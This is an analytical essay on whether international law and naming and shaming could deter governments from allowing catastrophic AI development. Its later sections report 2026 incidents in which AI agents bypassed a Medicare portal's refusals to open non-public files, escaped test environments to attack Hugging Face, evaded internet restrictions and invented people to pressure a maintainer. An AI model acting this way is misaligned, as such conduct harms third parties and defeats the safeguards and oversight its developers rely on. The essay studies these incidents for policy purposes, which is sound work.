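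Legal advice, court orders and reassurance about rivals all operate before a catastrophe, so, unlike reparation, they can be useful even if nobody would survive it. The prospect of extinction still affects how well they work. Lawyers have least influence when ministers believe that national survival is at stake, and ministers may believe that about losing an AI race as well as about extinction. Courts can help where judges are willing to order precautions, but most of the leading AI companies are in other countries.

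The Chayeses' approach works only if mistakes are survivable. Russia closed its CFC factories five years late, and the ozone layer could withstand the delay. A government that regulated an extinction-level system six months late might not get a second chance. Technical help and reporting would therefore have to come before the first dangerous training run.

Reassurance is the most promising. No government wants everyone to die, so if two rivals both take the danger seriously, each would rather wait as long as the other does. Cheating then gains them little, and the enforcement problem that Downs and his colleagues described becomes much smaller. But if one of them doesn't believe the danger is real, it will see cheating as a way to win. A legal duty can't make a government believe in the danger, but it could require both governments to have outsiders test their systems, which would at least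 give them the same evidence.

### A narrow binding agreement

Some of these difficulties would disappear if governments wrote the duty into a treaty. Stauffacher (2026) proposes such a treaty in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, which the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace published in July. It would cover only loss of human control over the most advanced AI systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Governments would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and incident reports, and would keep their freedom over everything else.

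Stauffacher models the treaty on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on extra safeguards for banks whose collapse could bring down the world's financial system and left most other banking rules to each country. The treaty would similarly cover only AI systems whose training took at least a set number of arithmetic operations and that had also shown abilities well beyond earlier systems. Negotiators would set that number between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, which is 10 to 100 times the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold regularly, because better methods let developers achieve the same results with less computation.

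The same rules would apply to American, Chinese and European systems, which Stauffacher thinks would make them easier for rivals to accept. Poorer countries would get help with computing power and access to open models in return for their support. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty made a similar bargain over peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing countries feel the nuclear powers never kept their side.

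Such a treaty would add to the general duty by settling for its members whether precaution covers AI and whether due diligence applies online. If it required an independent assessment before a large training run, a government would be in breach as soon as a run began without one, even if no harm had occurred. A government lawyer could then say clearly whether the government was complying. Because the treaty would protect an interest that all its members share, any of them could probably complain about a breach. Negotiators could also include a clause giving the ICJ jurisdiction, although the United States and China would probably resist it or opt out.

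The proposal gives much more detail on which systems the treaty would cover than on what governments would have to do about them. It needs a way to verify compliance, or it could end up like the germ weapons ban. Chesterman suggests an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also warns that fewer countries join stricter regimes, which is a serious problem when one absent country could endanger all the rest. A narrow treaty helps with this, but it still has to be demanding to stop a dangerous training run.

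A threshold also creates a gap, because developers could train a dangerous system just below it or make an older system dangerous with better software. Only the general duty would cover those systems, so the treaty should expressly preserve that duty. Otherwise a government could argue that the treaty allows anything below the threshold.

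## Naming and shaming: what studies of state conduct found

Naming and shaming is public criticism of a state for breaking a rule, meant to change its conduct. A government can criticise another this way for neglecting its duty to prevent a catastrophe, even if no court can hear the case. Defenders of the existing law rely on it heavily because it requires neither a victim nor the accused state's consent. Most of the research on whether it works concerns human rights, and some concerns climate change, so its likely effect on AI has to be inferred from other fields.

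### How criticism could change a government's mind

The government in the worked example let a risky training run go ahead without outside tests. Other governments might embarrass it into ordering the tests if four conditions held. Both sides would have to recognise a standard, such as a rule that outsiders must test a system before a large run. The other governments would have to be able to see that the standard had not been met. Ministers or voters would have to care what those governments thought, and ignoring the criticism would have to harm the government in some way.

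Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), describe how naming and shaming can hurt a government abroad and at home. Abroad, the government may lose status, struggle to attract partners, or face sanctions. At home, voters may learn something new about their government's conduct or start to worry about their country's reputation. But foreign criticism can backfire. Citizens may take it as an insult and rally behind their leaders, or conclude that everybody breaks the rule.

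### Criticism of human rights abuses

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first global statistical study of naming and shaming, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded whether Amnesty International, Newsweek, The Economist and the UN Commission on Human Rights had each criticized a country, then looked at how that country's government behaved the following year.

Torture and forced disappearances tended to increase with criticism. Each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise of 0.047 in torture and 0.029 in disappearances, both measured on a scale from 0 to 2. These increases are small. Criticism from all three sources was associated with a rise of about 0.14 in torture. Abuses of political rights, such as unfair elections, tended to fall with criticism, but in most tests the fall was too small to rule out chance.

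Hafner-Burton suggests two reasons for the difference. Some governments can pass an election law more easily than they can control their police. Others hold an election to satisfy foreign critics, then beat up the opposition to make sure they win. A government criticised for weak AI rules could similarly pass a strict law and give the inspectors no money.

Her figures don't prove that criticism caused the extra torture, because critics may pick countries where abuses are already getting worse. She tried to correct for this, but warned readers to treat the corrected results on torture and killing with particular caution. Snyder (2019), a political scientist, concluded that research offered "at best tenuous support" for a human rights strategy based on shaming.

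Other studies found that the effect of criticism depends on what accompanies it. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* reports that criticism from international organisations does little alone, but can help when local groups or other outsiders add their own pressure. *For better or worse* (2021) found that countries receiving both criticism and credit for progress later protected human rights better. Its explanation is that detailed, balanced reports help officials understand how to meet their obligations. Such guidance would be useful for AI, where even a willing regulator may not know what due diligence requires.

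The most encouraging study, *Get the word out* (Journal of Peace Research, 2024), argues that earlier researchers mostly asked whether criticism stopped abuses already under way, and so missed governments that never began abuses because they expected criticism. In 1994, for example, the Mexican army surrounded the Zapatistas, a small rebel group, and many people expected a massacre. The government negotiated instead, apparently because journalists and campaigners around the world were watching.

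The study measured this threat by the level of monitoring, meaning how much information about human rights a country produced and how many people were there to gather it. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool*, a summary of the research, monitoring between 1976 and 2017 cut the chance of new abuses by 30% in many countries. Actual criticism had no effect. The author attributes this to governments that commit abuses despite the threat having already allowed for the criticism.

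Countries that tolerate observers may be less abusive for other reasons, so monitoring may have less effect than this result suggests. On the other hand, closer observation should uncover more abuse, which would make monitoring seem less effective than it is. The result doesn't contradict Hafner-Burton's, since she measured what happened after governments were criticized, not what they did because they expected criticism.

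### Reputation before and after a disaster

In the AI example, the careless decision corresponds to the abuse in these studies, and the catastrophe comes later, if at all. The government could lose its reputation after the decision or after the catastrophe. The prospect of losing it after the catastrophe deters no better than the prospect of owing reparation, for the same reasons.

Critics can object to the decision itself as soon as the government lets the run go ahead. They can do so whether the risk is extinction or a three-week power cut, because in both cases they are still alive at that point.

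The monitoring study suggests that criticism would do the most good if ministers expected it before they decided. If the 30% figure carried over to AI, a government that would otherwise always skip the tests would order them three times in ten. In the worked example, this would lower the average risk from 3% to 2.7%. An effect of that size would be worth having, but most of the danger would remain. There is no particular reason to expect the same figure for AI.

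### The Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change comes closer to what an AI treaty might look like. Each country announces its own target and reports its progress. Nobody can fine a country for falling short, so the agreement depends on countries wanting to avoid embarrassment.

In 2018 Tingley and Tomz asked 2,884 American adults to imagine that the United States had joined the agreement and promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. Some read that the government then did nothing, others that it cut emissions by 5%, and others that it kept its promise. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed. The table gives the share who approved of what the government did.

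| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Criticism affected approval only when the government had kept part of its promise. Without criticism, approval was nine points higher when the government kept its whole promise than when it kept a fifth of it. When foreigners criticised only broken promises, the gap was about 30 points. Criticism lowered approval of the 5% cut by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

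In a second experiment, the government won back much of the lost support with only an apology and a promise to do more, which cut the fall in approval from 22 points to eight. Telling foreigners to mind their own business did little to change opinion.

A government with a weak AI law would be in the same position as the government that cut emissions by 5%. Many voters would give it credit for having a law at all, and foreign critics could point out how little the law required. But participants in the experiment gave their opinions after reading about the criticism. Most voters would never hear a foreign minister's comments on AI testing, and few would choose a government because of them.

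People who work on climate policy are fairly optimistic about naming and shaming. In a study published in 2023, Astrid Dannenberg and three colleagues surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists registered for the UN's climate conferences. According to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*, 77% supported comparing countries' efforts in this way, and 57% expected it to affect their own country's policy substantially. The optimists came mainly from democracies with good institutions, strong public concern about the climate and ambitious targets. These experts know their governments well, but their answers are only predictions, and many have spent years working on the process they were judging.

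Both studies suggest that criticism keeps a fairly willing government complying with a standard but has much less effect on a government that rejects it. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, despite criticism from many of its closest allies. Tingley and Tomz's scenario began with the country inside the agreement, so it couldn't test whether criticism would keep the country there.

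### Friends and rivals

In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman used statistics from many countries, survey experiments and case studies to explain why criticism so often fails. She argues that its effect depends on who the critic is. In an interview for the University of Chicago's *When does shaming work*, she said that governments take criticism from partners more seriously because they want to keep the partnership. They have less to lose from a rival's criticism, and it looks like an attempt to harm them, so they can easily reject it.

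Governments have the opposite incentive when they decide whom to criticise. Attacking a rival is easy and often popular, whereas criticising a friend puts trade or security at risk. Criticism is therefore most common between rivals, where it is least likely to help. According to Aloisi's review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, the United States was reluctant to condemn Saudi Arabia harshly for the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. Many Muslim countries that depend on Chinese investment have kept quiet about China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

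Naming and shaming can also do harm. When Western governments and campaigners condemned Uganda's plans for a harsh law against homosexuality, the Ugandan government called the criticism neocolonialism. President Yoweri Museveni signed the law in public in 2014 to show his country's independence. In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, Terman thinks that even limited American criticism helped get some dissidents out of prison, and that stronger criticism might have achieved more.

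Her theory doesn't fit every case. Tingley and Tomz found that criticism from allies moved American opinion on climate no more than criticism from other countries, although they measured voters' opinions rather than officials' actions. Partners can also criticize forcefully when the danger is near them, as Australia and New Zealand did over French nuclear tests.

Her argument is discouraging when applied to AI. American and Chinese officials would probably each treat the other's complaint about a training run as an attempt to slow down a competitor. Britain, Japan and the European Union would be more credible critics in Washington, but they rely on American chips and models.

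### Public accusations over cyberattacks

Human rights abuses usually leave witnesses, and carbon emissions are fairly easy to estimate. Dangerous AI work is harder to observe because it happens inside companies and government agencies, so cyberattacks may be a better comparison. For more than a decade, governments have publicly attributed cyberattacks to the states they think were responsible.

The best evidence that attribution can change state conduct is an agreement between the United States and China. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions. That September President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the Chinese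 groups it tracked had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

Attribution doesn't fully explain the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces had also contributed. The decline didn't last either. In November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was breaking the agreement.

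Later accusations achieved even less. In July 2021 the United States and many allies blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for breaking into Microsoft's email software. Less than two years later, Microsoft and several governments announced that another Chinese group was hidden in American utilities' networks. In February 2018 Western governments blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, a destructive program that did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Four years later Russia disabled a satellite network as it invaded Ukraine, cutting off internet customers there and elsewhere in Europe. North Korea has kept stealing despite repeated accusations, and took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in a single theft in February 2025.

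A few of these disputes concerned acts a state had tolerated, which is closer to the duty of prevention. In 2021 criminals based in Russia shut down a major American fuel pipeline and attacked hundreds of businesses, and President Joe Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act against such gangs. In January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 suspected members of one of them, saying it had acted at America's request. The cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Russian troops were already massing on the border in January, so the arrests may have been a bargaining move more than a response to criticism.

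This record may understate the effect of attribution, because nobody can count the attacks that governments called off for fear of exposure. Attribution also has other uses, such as helping victims find the intruders. But most of these accusations came from rivals that also spy on other countries' networks, and they seldom specified which rule of international law the attacker had broken. The 2015 agreement worked better, at least for a while, because it set a narrow rule, American investigators could show who was breaking it, and the threat of sanctions was credible.

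### Is there an agreed standard for AI?

Governments have at least one narrow standard for the use of AI. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. No comparable standard covers the training or release of dangerous systems.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on clear prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. OpenAI's chief scientist, the Chinese AI company Z.ai and a state-backed research institute in Beijing also signed. Its best-known political supporters are mostly former presidents and ministers, who can't commit their countries to an agreement.

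The campaign deliberately left the content of the red lines to scientists and diplomats, but it offered examples. One would ban systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another would ban developing systems that people couldn't immediately shut down after losing control of them.

After the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months and talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries. The same six kinds of danger came up every time, including loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. The organisers called this "potential convergence", but they could not point to an agreement between governments. They had hoped states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February, but the only achievement they list for that summit is a workshop held alongside it.

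Their own plan for the end of the year was also more modest than the call. They hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to start them. Even if the plan had fully succeeded, governments would only have been starting negotiations at the end of 2026.

In the meantime, critics can use the companies' own promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers pledged to define risks they would treat as intolerable. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, requires it to halt development of a system with critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. A foreign government could reasonably ask why the American government let a company break such a promise, but the company can rewrite its framework.

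### What outsiders can see

Governments can't hide some kinds of carelessness. Laws are public, so anyone can find out whether a country requires tests before a large training run.

It is much harder to see how officials handle a particular system. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures don't show what its computers are training. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it exempts the incident reports from public records requests. China publishes lists of registered AI services but not their test results. If a company privately warned its regulator about a system and the regulator did nothing, foreign governments would probably not hear of it.

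Spies might find out, but as with cyberattacks, their government would then have to either reveal how it knew, and perhaps lose the source, or make an accusation that others couldn't check.

Publishing more information wouldn't be enough either. *Making transparent the accountability deficit in the global climate regime* (Gupta and van Deursen, 2025) points out that climate reports sometimes reveal politically awkward facts that nobody then uses against the government concerned. The experts in Dannenberg's survey wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to do the criticising. But her co-author Emily Carlton, quoted by UC San Diego, said that such organisations rarely do this and that campaigners and journalists are better at it. An AI treaty would probably need both official inspectors to publish the facts and more outspoken people to criticise governments over them.

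### The price in Washington and Beijing

The American government has more to fear from criticism at home because it faces elections, a free press and a Congress that can hold hearings. It also attracts more criticism, at least on climate. *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges* (2026) notes that campaigners target democracies more often than other states. But criticism would have little effect on an administration that regarded AI safety rules as a foreign attempt to hold the country back.

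In Dannenberg's study, naming and shaming was expected to work least well in countries like China, where the government controls the press and faces no competitive elections. China can also punish its critics, as it did Australia for requesting an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. But China cares about its standing in developing countries, so their criticism might influence it more than criticism from the United States. Those countries would risk losing Chinese investment if they spoke out.

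Both countries want to sell AI abroad, which gives foreign customers some power. *Human Rights NGO Shaming and the Exports of Abusive States* found that abuse reduced a country's exports only when combined with public criticism. The effect disappeared when the buyers had similarly bad records. A country that is careless about AI might likewise keep the customers that are careless themselves.

The more a precaution costs, the larger the loss needed to change the decision. In the worked example, with a 50% chance that others would notice and respond, a loss of a little over $4 billion was enough to justify the six-month delay. If foreigners spent $40 billion a year on the country's AI services (another invented figure), critics would have to drive away about a tenth of a year's sales. To justify the $200 million test, they would need to drive away only about 1%. Losing a few cautious hospitals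 and banks as customers might be enough to make a government order the test, while a six-month halt would probably require other governments to restrict what their own companies could buy.

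## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and what governments did

In 2026 several American companies admitted that AI agents they were testing had broken into other people's computers, some of them abroad. If state responsibility can work after any AI accident, it should have worked after these, because the damage was small, the companies admitted what had happened, and every injured government could still complain. Australia is the clearest test, because an agent got into one of its government's websites.

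### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, the agent turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got around this and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

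Australia learned of this slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out a timeline from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, while reviewing old test and training runs. They told Australia on 10 September, by emailing an address for public tip-offs. The agency that runs Medicare didn't notice the email until the next afternoon. It took the portal offline on 15 September. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September.

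*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September. OpenAI's security staff had known about the intrusion for roughly three weeks by then, but nobody has shown that Altman knew.

Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's visits to three other government websites seemed normal. By the time a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October, the company had confirmed that its agents had taken data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state websites. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said the company should have told Australia sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed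 Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email.

### A complaint to the company

Australia did not publicly invoke American responsibility for the breach, though it may have protested privately to Washington, as governments sometimes do. Every outside contact recorded in Information Age's timeline up to 19 September is with OpenAI. Albanese then spoke to Altman in New York and told the UN General Assembly that the breach was unacceptable.

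Efforts to hold OpenAI responsible also made little progress. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would consider whether the company could be criminally charged. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the federal police later told parliament they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

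Australia had several reasons not to make a claim against the United States. There was little damage to pay for, and no court could have heard the case without American consent. The two countries are also close allies. On 2 September, eight days before OpenAI's email, Marles was in Washington to meet the vice president and the defence secretary. He told reporters that day that the alliance is the cornerstone of Australia's foreign and strategic policy, according to the transcript in Australian Minister for Defence's *Doorstop, Washington DC* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that the government also wants American AI companies to invest in Australia. West Germany, Britain and Sweden had similar reasons for not making claims against the Soviet Union after Chernobyl.

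Australia may also have thought it had little left to ask for. OpenAI had admitted the breach, apologised and promised to do better, which is much of what a state can claim under the law of state responsibility for an injury that can't be valued in money. But OpenAI's promise doesn't bind other American developers, and only the US government could have assured Australia that all of them would take more care.

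### The other intrusions

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" in its own account, according to The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* Hugging Face's chief executive wanted some way to hold AI companies accountable but said he had no plans to sue. Because both companies were American, no other state had an obvious claim.

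It did prompt companies to look for earlier intrusions, and they found several. The table shows when five of the known cases happened and when the victims or the public heard about them.

| Intrusion | When it happened | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a German website | Spring 2026 | September |
| Anthropic models get into three organisations | From April | Late July, and two of the three learned only from Anthropic |
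| OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Mid-July | Within days |
| OpenAI agent gets into a New South Wales government system | Around the start of October | Within 48 hours |

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 unauthorised actions across 122 test sessions, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw*. In the worst case, an agent tried to tamper with a real software project and invented people to pressure the person running it. If the institute was operating the agents, the tests would be Britain's own conduct, and an injured state would not need to argue that Britain had failed to restrain a company.

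### What the US government knew

OpenAI's staff are not US officials, so any Australian complaint would have had to be about what the US government failed to do. Whether the government breached its duty of prevention depends on what it knew or should have known, and on what it could reasonably have done.

The order of events weakens Australia's case. The Medicare intrusion happened in June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, although Australia didn't hear about it until two months after that attack. The July attack therefore can't prove that the United States should have foreseen the June intrusion. Even OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until August. Under the narrower test that UN experts adopted in 2021, which requires that a state actually knew or was warned in good faith, the United States almost certainly broke no duty to Australia in June.

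The broader test is what a careful government would have known. The US government was already worried about what advanced models could do to computer networks. That same month President Donald Trump signed an executive order built around cybersecurity, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) from GCSP, a security policy foundation in Geneva. But people mostly worried about criminals and hostile states using the models. Researchers had seen AI systems cheat on tests before, but some people had dismissed those examples as contrived, according to LawAI, an organisation that studies AI law. The danger that an agent would attack strangers while looking up health statistics was much less obvious.

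The excuse of having had no warning is much weaker after July. According to Mondaq, the attack on Hugging Face was reported to the FBI. On 4 August, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) told OpenAI in a letter that the company could not control its products and that people in their states might soon suffer "irreparable harm" as a result. A federal country is responsible under international law for the conduct of its states' officials as well as its national ones, so the letter makes it hard for the United States to claim that it had no warning.

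Ryan Calo, an American law professor, made a similar point about negligence lawsuits between private parties under American law. He told the AFP news agency, in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, that proving such an incident could have been anticipated "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The same reasoning applies to due diligence, because both negligence and due diligence depend on what a careful person or government would have expected.

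The New South Wales intrusion came more than two months after the Hugging Face incident, so it would make a better case against the United States than the Medicare intrusion, even though it attracted much less attention. A court would still ask whether the American government had been warned specifically about that kind of test and had a fair chance to act. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania knew of mines in a particular stretch of water, which is considerably more specific than knowing that agents sometimes escape.

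### What it could have required

The June order directed federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It expressly rejected compulsory licensing. Even a compulsory version of the scheme would not have covered the Medicare agent, which was an internal model running during an evaluation. A rule that applies only at release does not cover the months of training and testing beforehand, when all the intrusions in the table happened.

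The government could have made more useful rules at little cost by requiring companies to monitor agents during tests, search their records for past intrusions and tell victims promptly. OpenAI now does all three. It told the Australian committee that it monitors training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. This monitoring allowed it to warn New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

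The search for past incidents costs OpenAI more than $500,000 a day, or at least $180 million over a year. That is close to the price of the cheaper test in the worked example, and no government is forcing OpenAI to pay it. The United States would struggle to argue that a careful state could not afford such precautions.

It could argue that a president can't simply order them and that Congress takes time. International law doesn't let a state use its constitution as an excuse for breaking an obligation, but a court judging due diligence would probably allow a reasonable period for passing a law. Two months is very short by that standard, though two years would not be.

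Australia would also have had to show what kind of wrong it had suffered. Access to a few file names and some health statistics is probably not significant harm. Australia could instead have argued that the agent violated its sovereignty by entering a government system without permission. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule online, and Britain has maintained since 2018 that it isn't.

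### The lawyers' reactions

Tsvetelina van Benthem discusses the incidents in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. She describes them as matters between companies, or between companies and governments, but says such incidents might affect relations between states before long. Her example is a state whose defensive AI attacks another country without being told to. It would then matter whether a state can violate another's sovereignty by accident, which she treats as an open question.

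According to Talita Dias's 2025 argument, international law arguably requires states to exercise due diligence over the companies that develop agents. If so, the Medicare case already concerned the United States, whatever anyone intended. This is compatible with van Benthem's view, which was about the duty to respect sovereignty. But a government that read only van Benthem might conclude that it had no complaint to make yet.

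Lawyers disagree more openly about American domestic law. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) suggests a prosecutor could argue that a company is reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards and has the model exploit software weaknesses with even limited internet access. Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. The Indian Express expects most civil claims to depend on proving negligence, but Mondaq would treat such testing as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, for which a company must pay for harm even if it was careful. State attorneys general think consumer protection law may apply, but Alan Raul, a Harvard Law School lecturer, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that this was a "stretch" because the July tests were internal and did not directly harm consumers.

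Gaps in domestic liability law also matter between states, because due diligence includes having suitable rules. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for the companies that develop the models. LawAI had already pointed out that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. A country that leaves such gaps open long after a public warning will find it harder to argue that it exercised due diligence.

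### What changed in Australia

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. It plans to create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose heavy penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026) and to make companies report breaches (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). One recommendation is that officials consider a new crime of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes some of the recommendations. The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings, and the legislation is not due until 2027.

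The intrusion clearly caused the review and probably the emphasis on reporting. But Australia was already interested in regulating AI. In July, before it knew about the breach, the government had set up an office to design national AI standards. Australia also didn't need the law of state responsibility for any of this, because it can regulate companies that do business there whether or not the United States has broken a duty.

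### What changed in the United States

The federal government's actions are harder to link to the intrusions. On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it, though it may have given investigators more to ask about.

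On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The intrusions were then in the news and may well have influenced the idea, but the two governments were talking about AI dangers before any of the intrusions became public. According to GCSP, the American treasury secretary had announced a joint protocol in May to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The channel would not have helped Australia, which isn't part of it.

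Four days later Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It might count as a small step towards due diligence, but a government worried about its legal duties to other states would more likely have wanted a binding agreement.

### Why OpenAI changed its behaviour

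OpenAI changed more than any government did, and it had at least four possible motives.

Existing law is the weakest explanation for OpenAI's disclosures. The company seems to have had no clear obligation to tell Australia about the breach, and Kwon described its disclosures as voluntary. Fear of future law is a more plausible explanation. By August, state attorneys general were asking OpenAI to preserve its records of the July attack, and *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) describes an inquiry by 15 of them. A company that expects officials to read its files has a reason to search them first. But this was a threat of American law against an American company, and no foreign state was involved.

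The evidence for publicity is better. OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell Australia about an intrusion its staff had already documented, but after the Australian uproar it took at most two days to tell New South Wales. This doesn't prove that the uproar caused the change. By 18 September, six days before Albanese went public, OpenAI had already promised to publish within six business days the incidents that were ready for disclosure, and Australian officials were worried that the company would announce the breach before they did. The promise suggests that earlier publicity, or OpenAI's own second thoughts, had begun to change its practice before Australia said anything publicly.

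When a company holds back a model, it is almost impossible to tell whether it fears commercial harm or something worse. In late September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its task and its authorisation (Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*). A company would hold back such a system whether it feared losing control of its models or feared that customers would complain when the system did things they hadn't asked for.

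The pauses in training are better evidence of fear, because customers don't see training and a pause lets competitors catch up. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and stopped work on its most capable models again in September. The Press Trust of India traced the second pause to an agent that got past restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. The first explanation suggests that OpenAI was alarmed by its own system, but if the second is right, it may also have been alarmed by the American government.

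In these accounts, no official or executive cited a duty owed by one state to another as a reason. Such a duty may still have influenced decisions, since government lawyers give much of their advice in private, but the stated reasons are enough to explain what happened.

### Could near misses deter instead?

Weil's plan to charge companies for near misses depends on near misses happening, and in 2026 they happened often. That is mildly encouraging, because it means at least some failures of control show up in small ways first. Frequent near misses also mean that many small, nearly certain charges can deter as much as one enormous charge that probably never comes. In the worked example, the government needed to expect a bill of more than $200 billion after a catastrophe to justify a $2 billion delay. Suppose instead that regulators could charge for 100 intrusions a year, and that the precaution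 would prevent half of them. A charge of $40 million per intrusion would then justify the delay, and $4 million would justify the $200 million test.

But several victims learned of the intrusions only because the company told them, so charging companies for every near miss would encourage them to keep quiet. If outsiders would discover a hidden intrusion one time in ten, a company that owes $10 million for an intrusion it reports will do better by hiding it unless the penalty for hiding is above $100 million. Australia seems to have noticed the problem, since it expects to protect companies from some penalties if they report in time. That protection encourages reporting, but it also weakens the deterrent against intrusions by reducing what companies owe for them, so the penalty for concealment has to be very heavy.

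Weil's own worry that companies might prevent only the small accidents applies here too. Training agents to stay out of other people's computers would end most of the charges, but it might do little about a system that helps somebody build a biological weapon, or one that has learned to behave well whenever it detects monitoring.

States could not impose such charges on each other under the present rules, and Australia did not publicly ask the United States for an apology. Near misses can still remove a state's excuse of ignorance. After July 2026 the American government could no longer plausibly claim it did not know that a company's agents might escape from a test and attack third parties. Other governments can point this out before the next large training run, when a protest is still useful even if the danger is extinction. By early December no government was known to have made that complaint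 to Washington.
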